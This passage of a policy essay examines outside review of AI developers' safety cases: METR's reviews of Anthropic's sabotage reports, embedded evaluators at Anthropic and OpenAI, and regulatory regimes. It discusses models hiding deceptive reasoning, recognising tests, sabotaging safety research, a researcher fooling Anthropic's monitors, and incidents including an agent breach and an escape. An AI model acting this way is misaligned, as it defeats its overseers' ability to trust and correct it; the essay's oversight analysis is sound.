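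METR asked Anthropic to complete an assurance checklist of assumptions that would undermine the argument if false. One was that training had not penalised the model for writing down thoughts about deception or other misbehaviour, since such penalties can teach a model to hide those thoughts. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

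This is probably the best example of what an outside reviewer can add. Anthropic's staff believed something convenient about their own training process, and nobody had checked it carefully until an outsider asked. The company doesn't seem to have been hiding anything.

METR also wanted to know whether Anthropic's answers matched what its employees believed. Anthropic invited volunteers on its internal Slack, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By publication, METR had done only one interview and had noticed no substantial inconsistencies. If one in ten employees had known that an answer was wrong, one interview with a randomly chosen employee would have had a 10% chance of reaching someone who knew. METR would have needed 29 such interviews to raise that chance to 95% (1 − 0.9^29). The actual chances could differ because volunteers aren't a random sample.

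To judge how capable Opus 4 was likely to be, METR relied on Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computation had gone into it than into earlier models. METR couldn't verify those estimates directly.

METR also reviewed the redactions. Anthropic had removed relatively little, mostly technical details about training, and had marked each cut in the public version. METR thought the cuts were justified. It found only one group material to its own assessment, the estimates and details of how the models differed. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a description of what it had shared. Readers can't check a redacted passage, so it helps a good deal if someone who has read it can tell them whether it matters.

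METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion and still had three objections that it considered significant.

| Anthropic's argument | METR's objection |
|---|---|
| To hide a deceptive motive, Opus 4 would have to plan without writing its reasoning down, which is very unlikely | Hiding a motive might be simple enough to do by habit, particularly after training that discouraged the model from revealing it |
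| Opus 4's awareness of being tested had not compromised the alignment assessment | The model might recognise a test without any written reasoning |
| Sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data would be too complex for Opus 4 | Anthropic didn't explain how it judged the complexity, which depends on its own precautions |

The objections about hidden motives and test awareness both come from the possibility that Opus 4 could do simple misaligned reasoning without writing it down. That would weaken the claims that it couldn't hide its reasoning and that it had no dangerous goals. METR still thought this unlikely, partly because of experience with earlier models and partly because Opus 4 wasn't capable enough for it to matter much. METR's agreement therefore depended heavily on Opus 4's limited capabilities, and readers shouldn't assume it applies to a much stronger model.

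An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version lists 3 and 9. Anthropic fixed many of the original issues, but some of the issues in the published version are new, so the difference doesn't measure exactly how much it fixed. The fixes improved the report, but METR had no chance to influence the release of Opus 4, which Anthropic had been selling for three months when the review began.

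METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and Anthropic was entitled to check the review before publication but made no changes. METR thought the check was reasonable, given how sensitive the material was, and had an informal understanding that it would cover only confidential information. Such an understanding is enough when the review is favourable, but nobody has tested this one with a review that could have stopped a launch.

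### The reviews of 2026

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR had access to five passages missing from the public version, a draft of the internal stress-test review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument, in its February risk report, that models up to Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research.

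Each time, METR published one review of the original report and another that took account of changes made or expected since. This is an improvement on 2025, when outsiders saw the final review and a count of the earlier issues. If a reviewer publishes only a verdict on the corrected version, readers can't tell how weak the original argument was or what the reviewer contributed.

In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR disagreed with two parts of Anthropic's argument about automated research. Anthropic had used a survey as evidence, but METR's own research had found that people answering similar surveys are poorly calibrated. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. A developer whose researchers worked twice as fast might reach the next dangerous ability much sooner,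 even if no model could do a researcher's whole job.

The review also shows how quickly this work goes out of date. It covered Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and METR noted that it didn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic already had. Ten weeks is a reasonable time to review a serious argument, but flagship models are now replaced about that often, so a reviewer who starts from nothing each time will usually be assessing the previous model.

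METR has tried two ways around this. First, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it assessed the risk from several companies' internal use of AI at once, under agreements that gave the companies no right to approve the joint publication. METR acknowledged that this pilot wasn't designed to provide robust accountability. Second, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and could disable or fool the existing monitors with modest effort. A reviewer is unlikely to discover that kind of weakness by reading a document.

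### Evaluators inside Anthropic

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding independent evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first team with employee-like access.

Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's risk assessment staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. Customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture are off limits.

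The rules on publication are unusually strong. METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices, and the company can't veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information that falls into narrow categories agreed in advance, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified, without revealing what was removed. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open during the talks.

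METR is the only evaluator with these terms. Evaluators in Anthropic's middle tier get less information but have similar publication rights. Those in the bottom tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the bottom tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. It should arguably have stronger publication rights on this subject. Anthropic has more reason to withhold details about weapons than about most things, but it could do that with narrow redactions, without the right to block SecureBio's conclusions.

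Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiners. They work for a regulator with legal powers, and the bank can't end the supervision over a report it dislikes.

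Anthropic pays Accenture, the consultancy it named as its first embedded evaluator, for its work, and is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funds, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture and Anthropic have also run a joint business group since December 2025. Anthropic requires that evaluators hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is presumably large enough to survive losing one client, but a damning report would hurt its joint business with Anthropic. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess.

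### OpenAI's narrower programme

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's promise of employee-level access. The terms that Apollo accepted fell short of that access.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
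|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Conversations with staff | Much as between colleagues | With staff OpenAI has approved; Apollo can ask for others |
| What the company withholds | Customer data, privileged material, model architecture | Anything it cites as technically infeasible, a security risk or intellectual property |
| Publication | No veto; METR can publicly dispute redactions | Two reports, with redactions |
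| Announced power to stop a run or release | None | None |

The restriction on conversations may matter more than the limits on documents. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack, and that employees help reviewers find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

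Employees may hesitate to talk to outside assessors even when the rules allow it. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), but OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, an employee deciding whether to approach an assessor will have heard about the dismissals. A company could reduce this hesitation by stating in writing what staff may tell an assessor without asking permission.

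The scope is also limited. According to ITPro, METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Mother Jones, whose publisher has sued OpenAI, points out in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI itself described METR's assessment as less expansive than the one METR had proposed in October. If the run is the one OpenAI restarted on 28 August, METR's agreement came more than eleven weeks after the restart, too late to inform the decision to resume.

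Unlike the others, Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers debug models during training, and its findings are mainly for them. This could make the models safer, but it makes Goodfire more like a member of the development team. Somebody else should review any later safety case that relies on alignment work Goodfire helped with.

By December 2026, METR was working inside Anthropic with broad access and a right to publish. OpenAI had signed contracts for narrower work, and if Apollo started in mid-November, its four months would end in mid-March 2027. Neither company had announced that an evaluator could stop a training run or a release.

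It isn't obvious that outside evaluators should be able to veto a release. METR can judge whether an argument is sound, but it has no more right than Anthropic to decide how much risk the public should bear. An evaluator with a veto would also share responsibility for every release it allowed, and might become reluctant to admit that it had missed something. But publishing the evaluator's report is a weak check on its own if the report appears after the launch. A company could strengthen that check and still keep the decision by agreeing not to go ahead until the board has received the evaluator's assessment, along with any complaint about access the evaluator lacked.

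OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, one of the principles described in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense for a jailbreak that anyone could copy, but less sense for a finding that an argument is unsound, which readers can't use to attack anything. The length of the delay should therefore depend on what the finding would let an attacker do, with a fixed maximum so that a launch can't happen while the finding is still unpublished.

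### Grading how hard the auditors looked

A company can truthfully call a model "independently reviewed" whether the reviewers had two days or two months. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside auditors rigorously assess leading companies' safety and security practices, with graded levels of assurance. The grade would show readers how much confidence an audit can support, separately from whether the company passed.

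One way to grade an outside review is to ask what a dishonest company would have to do to pass it. To mislead METR in 2025, Anthropic could have given false answers on the checklist and hoped that the interviewed employee didn't know better. To mislead the team now at the company, it would also have to keep the truth out of internal tools and everyday conversations for months. Nobody has suggested that Anthropic did or would do either. But an audit has to be useful even to readers who don't trust the company, and by that measure the new arrangement deserves a considerably higher grade.

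A grade also discourages false comparisons. At OpenAI, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face attack. They had two days on site at first and six in the end, or at most 18 person-days in total. Their inquiry was useful, but without a grade, a headline writer could treat it as equal to a review that lasted ten weeks.

Aidan Homewood, another contributor to *Frontier AI Auditing*, and colleagues proposed third-party compliance reviews in 2025. In these reviews, an outsider checks whether a company has followed its own safety framework. The reviewer doesn't have to decide whether a model is safe. She might ask OpenAI for its written reasons for accepting the remaining risk of a release, or check whether the board's safety committee received a report before a decision took effect. Someone with access to the minutes could probably find out in an afternoon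 whether the committee knew about the safety failures before the Hugging Face breach.

Compliance reviews work well for facts like these, because they leave records and checking them doesn't require a theory of how models think. The reviews work less well where the framework is vague, as when OpenAI says that determinations "may be reviewed" with its advisory group. A reviewer should list such clauses, because readers need to know where a framework is too vague to be violated. Somebody still has to review the safety case, since a company may comply with rules that are too weak. The next section discusses whether governments should require such audits by law.

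### Security, money and people

Every additional person with access to a frontier developer's systems is another possible source of leaks. METR disclosed on its website that it had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Having evaluators work on the developer's own equipment and premises addresses much of this concern, since six evaluators then pose a risk similar to that of six more employees. The METR team at Anthropic is also kept separate from other METR staff, even those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

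The most sensitive information can also be the most relevant. A model's architecture can determine whether people can read its reasoning, so it bears directly on any claim about monitoring. Anthropic withholds model architectures because evaluators may also work for competitors, though it says it generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when they really matter. If a company refuses a request for such information, the evaluators should at least be able to report the refusal publicly.

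Cost looks like a smaller obstacle. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, for all its work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asks who will pay evaluators in the long run, and donors may not want to pay forever. One answer would be a levy on developers, paid into a fund they don't control. This would also take the choice of reviewer away from the company.

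Few people can do outside reviews. METR is inside Anthropic, under contract to OpenAI and involved in investigating incidents at both, so a flaw it tends to miss could go undetected in both companies' safety cases. Even excellent reviewers have limited tools. In the Hugging Face inquiry, the researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative about anything beyond the test.

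Developers can ease the shortage of experts by using them only for work that needs their expertise. An experienced auditor from another industry could do most of a compliance review, which would leave METR's staff free to examine the claims about alignment.

### Dependence and publicity

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer still depends on it for access, and everyone involved knows that a harsh review could mean the reviewer isn't invited back. The company can also consult several reviewers secretly and publish only the most favourable answer. Suppose a reviewer approves 90% of sound safety cases and 30% of flawed ones, and half of all cases are sound. If the company asks only one reviewer, an approval raises the chance that the case is sound from 50% to 75%. If it asks three independent reviewers, at least one approves 99.9% of sound cases and about 66% of flawed ones. The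 published approval then raises the chance to only 60%, even though each reviewer is as honest and careful as before.

A public register of outside reviews would fix most of the problems caused by a company's control over them. The company would name its reviewers and their questions before the work starts, and the register would show any review that ended early or was never published. Longer contracts would also help, because a reviewer with three years left on a contract has less to fear from writing one critical report. But as long as developers choose their own reviewers, sceptical readers have a reason to discount the reviewers' praise.

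The Long-Term Benefit Trust could ease the problem at Anthropic because it has no financial stake in the company and can request an external review of a risk report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the trust had not requested one for the August report and says he would have liked it to. A reviewer chosen by the trust would still depend on Anthropic for access, but the executives who wanted the launch wouldn't have made the choice.

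Companies also have an interest in presenting a narrow approval as a broad one. METR agreed that sabotage risk from Opus 4 was low, which has no bearing on whether Opus 4 could help someone make a weapon. METR says it will openly describe the scope, access and limitations of its work at Anthropic, and its earlier reviews did this well, but few customers will read the reviews. A contract could require the developer to name the model and the claim reviewed, and to quote the reviewer's most serious disagreement, whenever it mentions the review in public.

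## How could governments and industry bodies use safety cases?

METR and Apollo can examine a developer's internal work because the developer agreed to give them access. A government can require a company to show its reasoning and can impose consequences based on it. The ways of doing this differ mainly in what happens when the company's argument is weak.

### Four public uses

The least interventionist use of safety cases is to inform governments. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could require a safety case whenever a developer deploys a frontier model, without the power to penalise the developer or restrict the model. Officials would learn about the best safety practices and could draw on them when writing rules for less advanced developers. They would also gain experience reviewing safety cases before their verdicts had consequences.

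A regulator can also use safety cases to check compliance. The law requires developers to manage severe risks but lets them choose how, and each developer uses its safety case to show that it has done enough. If the regulator isn't convinced, it can fine the developer or order changes, but by then customers may have been using the model for months.

When a safety case is a condition of permission, as it is for nuclear sites, the company has to wait until the regulator accepts it. A slow review then keeps a model that may be harmless off the market, rather than leaving one that may be dangerous on sale, as happens when a regulator is slow to check compliance.

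After something has gone wrong, a court could use a safety case to help decide whether the developer was negligent. Suppose that criminals use a model to shut down a hospital, and the safety case lists their method as an open doubt that nobody followed up. That entry would be strong evidence for the hospital's lawyers, much as the open hazard H73 was for the Nimrod inquiry. If someone had investigated the doubt and given good reasons for accepting it, the safety case would help the developer instead.

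The drawback is that a company expecting a lawsuit may tell its staff not to write down their doubts, and a safety case without honest doubts is of little use. A legislature could limit the use of such documents in court, but that would take evidence away from victims. Australia faces a similar problem with incident reports. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that the government's plan for new AI legislation does not address limited-use protections for what companies disclose in incident reports. A sensible compromise might protect recorded doubts only if the company acted on them.

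Courts may also have to judge safety before any harm occurs. In September 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its guardrails. Mowshowitz doesn't know whether the lawsuit has merit, and some commentators expected it to fail on free-speech grounds. A judge who did consider the request would need to assess the guardrails quickly, and a safety case with a dissent attached would help more than assertions from each side's lawyers.

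### Safety cases or specific rules?

The main alternative is for the regulator to specify what developers must do. It could, for example, require every biology filter to block 99% of a standard set of harmful requests. Under a safety case regime it would instead ask the developer to show that its safeguards, whatever they are, keep the risk acceptable. Buhl and colleagues compare the two approaches on points that include these:

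| | Specific rules | Safety cases |
|---|---|---|
| Flexibility | Can go out of date and lock in poor practice | Let developers adopt new methods as models change |
| Expertise | The regulator has to know what works | The developer has to know, and the regulator has to judge its argument |
| Developer's costs | Usually lower, with more legal certainty | Usually higher |
| Regulator's costs | High when writing the rules, low when checking them | Possibly lower at the start, high for every review |
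| Consistency | Everyone faces the same test | Depends on the reviewer's judgement |
| Gaming | Companies can exploit loopholes | A weak argument may get past a reviewer |
| Capture | Industry can lobby over the rules | Reviewers have more room to do favours and may come to rely on industry for their knowledge |

A developer could game the filter rule by training its filter on requests like those in the standard set. The filter could then score 99.5% and still miss most of what a real attacker would type. An inspector applying the rule would have to pass it, but someone reviewing a safety case could object that the test doesn't represent real attacks.

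Relying on judgement makes regulators' decisions less consistent. Suppose that a regulator's staff accept a borderline safety case 70% of the time. Two companies that submit equally good borderline cases will then get different answers 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), and the one that is rejected will suspect favouritism. Regulators can reduce the problem by publishing their review guidelines and the reasons for each decision. This also helps third parties check the regulator's work, which would otherwise be hard because much of a safety case may be secret.

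Buhl and colleagues think which of the two approaches is better depends on the circumstances. They list six conditions that favour safety cases. In 2024 they judged that most of these conditions probably held for frontier AI, and more evidence is available now.

| Condition | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Good rules are hard to write | OpenAI settled its safeguards for Critical models only after Astra had reached that level | Mostly |
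| Rules are slow to change | New York passed its frontier AI law in June 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027 | Yes |
| Developers know more than regulators | Australia's government learned in September of a breach by an OpenAI agent in June | Yes |
| The risk is high | OpenAI classed Astra as Critical for cyberattacks | Yes for cyberattacks; experts disagree about some other dangers |
| The requirement covers few developers | METR counted twelve companies with published frontier safety policies in December 2025 | Yes, for now |
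| Those developers can bear the cost | The leading companies already pay for long risk reports and outside assessors | Yes for the leaders |

The conditions favour safety cases at least as strongly as they did in 2024. But the developer is the right party to write the argument, and the regulator a poor judge of it, for the same reason: the gap in knowledge between them. Buhl and colleagues say safety cases are more appropriate once basic best practices exist and the regulator can review the cases effectively, and neither is yet true of frontier AI.

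A mixture of specific rules and safety cases seems best. Buhl and colleagues suggest specific rules for dangers that people understand well, and think regulators could turn the best practices in safety cases into rules for later systems of similar capability. OpenAI's practice of storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them is a good candidate for such a rule, because it is easy to check, helps every later investigation and needs no long argument to justify it. No rule can currently settle whether a model would deceive its overseers, so the developer should have to argue that point in a safety case.

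### Europe's model reports

The European Union comes closest to requiring a safety case by law. Under Article 55 of its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks (severe risks with effects across the Union), report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Developers that don't sign it must show that they comply by other adequate means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

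Suppose the developer of Model K, the invented model with a biology filter, has signed. It first writes a safety framework in which it defines risk levels and states which are acceptable. It then tests Model K, with a safety margin to allow for mistakes in the tests and later improvements in the model. It may go ahead only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable.

The developer explains this decision in a model report. There it must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and give the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For Model K, one such condition would be a jailbreak that the filter can't stop. The developer must also describe how it made the decision and whether input from outsiders informed it. These requirements cover much of what a safety case contains, though the code doesn't require anyone to write a dissent.

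Independent outsiders must normally evaluate the model as well. The developer can skip this step if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The code gives a public call lasting 20 working days as an example of an adequate search. The second exception is understandable because so few people can do this work, but a developer that offered evaluators poor terms could easily qualify for it.

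The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, receives the report by the time the model goes on sale. A developer acting in good faith can send an interim version and deliver the full report up to 15 working days later. The developer doesn't need the AI Office's approval before release, so the office's staff will usually read the argument when Europeans are already using the model.

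Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce the risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

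This is a power to remove a model after release, so it is nearly useless for published weights.

### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outsiders were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use, so officials should learn about some dangers before a model is released.

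The law makes a company's own promises enforceable, but it doesn't require a developer to argue that a particular model is safe enough, and it gives nobody the power to refuse a release. Google's framework, for example, requires a safety case at its critical capability levels. If Google released a model at one of those levels without a safety case, California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. A public finding that Google broke its own safety rules would harm it more than a fine of that size. Google could also change the promise, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

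New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, where California usually allows 15 days, and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed the ban. A developer accused of breaking the ban would have needed something like a safety case to defend itself.

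Two other Californian bills deal with the people who check developers. In its 2025 form, SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers' safety, and certification would have given developers a defence in some lawsuits over injury or property damage. A certifier could ask for a safety case, and the legal defence would give companies a reason to write a good one. But if companies could choose their certifier, they would be tempted to pick the least demanding. AB 1405, also in its 2025 form, would have required AI auditors to register with the state and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct. It would not itself have required developers to be audited.

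OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law proposed codifying state laws and bills, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. In September, OpenAI went further and asked Congress for common protocols for testing and independent assessment, and for mandatory "alignment-evaluation gates before deployment", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. It also backed four California bills on subjects including independent evaluation and standards for auditors. Depending on who judges the result, a gate could be a real condition for deployment or a form that the company fills in for itself.

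Australia plans national legislation because an OpenAI agent took information from a government health portal in June. Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* reports Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's complaint that OpenAI took too long to tell his government. A new regulator would require frontier companies to manage serious risks, publish safety frameworks, allow independent evaluation and report incidents quickly. Companies that didn't comply would face penalties, but the announced duties don't include getting approval for a model.

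### The White House accord

The US federal government has preferred voluntary arrangements. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme under which officials could examine frontier models before public release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). On 29 September he and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

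Each company promised four layers of oversight: internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The committee receives reports from both the internal team and the outsider, and has to make sure that the company fixes the reported problems. This structure looks a lot like the Three Lines Model with an outsider added.

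The accord does not call for an argument that a model is safe enough. An auditor could truthfully report that every monitor works as designed even if nobody had checked whether the monitors cover the right dangers. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The companies could fill much of the gap by agreeing that the board committee must receive a safety case, with the auditor's objections, before each major release.

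The accord's signatories accept that its measures may later become law, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Until then, a company that ignores the measures risks little more than embarrassment.

### Who would set the standards?

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a more formal arrangement in July 2026. He wants a standards body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government oversight. AI companies would fund it, and independent technical experts would hold most of the seats on its board. According to TechCentral, developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

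The second stage would in effect be a public veto, based more on tests than on arguments. A pass would show that a model had met the protocol for cyber, biological and deception risks, but not that the protocol covered every serious danger or that the model had behaved naturally during the tests. Hassabis's proposed body could deal with this by requiring developers to submit a safety case and using its own test results to check the most important claims.

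In June, Dario Amodei called for a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with legal authority to block unsafe models. Such an agency would answer to elected politicians and wouldn't depend on the industry's goodwill, but Congress would have to create it. Sriram Krishnan, then the White House's senior AI adviser, told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI", referring to the Food and Drug Administration, which approves new medicines.

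Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a body of their own, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that it would operate without government oversight and might start by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. According to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the White House had drafted an order for a joint public and private regulator, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly objected. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

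SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, work out what companies' existing safety promises mean in practice, and accredit auditors. Accrediting auditors may be the most useful of these, because developers now choose their own reviewers with no common standard of competence. SAFA could also publish a template for safety cases and guidance on reviewing them, which would make cases from different companies easier to compare.

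The planners hadn't settled whether SAFA would test models itself or how it would divide the work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that already does some testing. They didn't expect SAFA to cover Meta or many open-source developers at first, and critics worry that the founders could set standards that keep competitors out. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, was among the people being considered as a scientific adviser. She is well qualified, but METR might need accreditation from SAFA, in which case somebody else would have to handle its application.

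SAFA as planned also lacks two features of FINRA, which makes the comparison less reassuring. American stockbrokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, and a government agency supervises its rules. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, argues that comparable international standards bodies worked because breaking their rules carried real penalties, and that without penalties their standards would only be suggestions.

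### OpenAI's shared thresholds

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI systems may surpass human abilities. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that keeping people in control is a reason both to build AI and to limit it. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before building more powerful systems. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. The limits could rise as safeguards improve and people become more capable.

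Such a demonstration would have to be a safety case or something very like it. A developer would argue that its monitors will still work on a model that doesn't exist yet, using evidence from weaker models and smaller training runs. The proposal's advantage over a release test is that the developer has to make this argument before it spends the money and builds the dangerous system.

The proposal needs a common way of testing models as well as an enforcer, because perplexity is hard to compare across companies. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* suggests a partial solution. It calls for evaluators to disclose exactly which system they tested, which tools it had, how they tried to draw out its abilities and how they checked the results. A reviewer could then at least tell whether two companies had measured the same thing.

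Competition law complicates any private agreement to hold models back. Mowshowitz observes that the problem disappears if companies act in response to a law or a lawsuit. Companies that want to slow down together therefore have a reason to ask for legislation.

### Who can refuse a release?

The table compares what each arrangement asks of a developer with the power it gives to anyone outside the company.

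| Arrangement | Must the developer argue that the model is safe enough? | Outside check | Outside power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Yes, in the model report | Independent evaluation, with exceptions | Restriction, withdrawal or recall; no prior approval |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No; mainly disclosure | No mandatory audit | None |
| White House accord | No | Auditor or evaluator that the company engages | None |
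| Australia's plan | Not announced | Developers must allow independent evaluation | None announced |
| SAFA, as planned | Not announced | Accredited auditors; possibly its own tests | None announced |
| Hassabis's standards body | Not announced; the model must pass tests | The body's own tests | A required pass, in the second stage |
| Amodei's federal agency | He wants mandatory risk assessments | Not announced | Power to block |

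The American government can already remove a model without any of these arrangements. In June 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, placed Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls a few days after their launch. Amazon researchers had got around one of Fable's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, they only asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and it identified vulnerabilities and once wrote code to exploit them. Anthropic showed that weaker rival models could do the same, but it had to switch both models off worldwide overnight. It restored access two weeks later, after negotiations that it said had no rules or established procedure.

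The dispute was about how much danger Fable added to what was already available. A safety case can make a claim about that and support it. If officials had a safety case from before the launch, they could have checked whether it covered requests to repair code. They might still have ordered the shutdown, but both sides would have known which claim Anthropic had to fix.

### Should a public authority have a veto?

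The best argument for a veto is that a company doesn't bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. Lawsuits can't fully correct this, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion expects to gain $50 billion from a release that has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can lose only its own value, so its expected loss is $10 billion and the release looks profitable. A court would also reach the case too late to help the victims. Refusing a release of open weights works only beforehand, because nobody can recall them.

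A veto would also help companies that want to be careful. OpenAI complained that its September pause put it at a disadvantage. If every developer in the participating countries needed permission, none of them would fall behind the others by waiting for it. Chinese developers are the obvious exception. Hassabis would apply his tests to models from any country, but he doesn't explain how an American body would make foreign companies submit their models.

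Opponents can point out that regulators have biased incentives too. Officials get the blame for a disaster they allowed, while few people notice the medical discovery that a blocked model would have made. Officials may therefore refuse approval too often. Politicians could also abuse the power. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned after the Fable shutdown that export controls had become a tool against any AI company that "becomes inconvenient". A formal veto with published reasons and an appeal would be harder to abuse than an overnight order, though the government would still have export controls.

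A veto over releases would also not have covered the Hugging Face attack or OpenAI's September escape, which happened during testing and training. A law that only covers release could encourage developers to keep their most dangerous models for internal use, where fewer people can see what those models do. The requirement should therefore extend to training runs and internal use in which very capable models have access to outside systems.

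The most practical objection is that governments don't have the staff to review safety cases. Industry insiders doubt that CAISI has enough expertise or money to examine increasingly complex models, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Barrett's team spent about four person-months on one argument about one danger. If a safety case covers four dangers, a full review would take about 16 person-months at that rate. Six developers that each release four major models a year would produce 24 cases, and reviewing them would take 384 person-months, or 32 people working full-time for a year.

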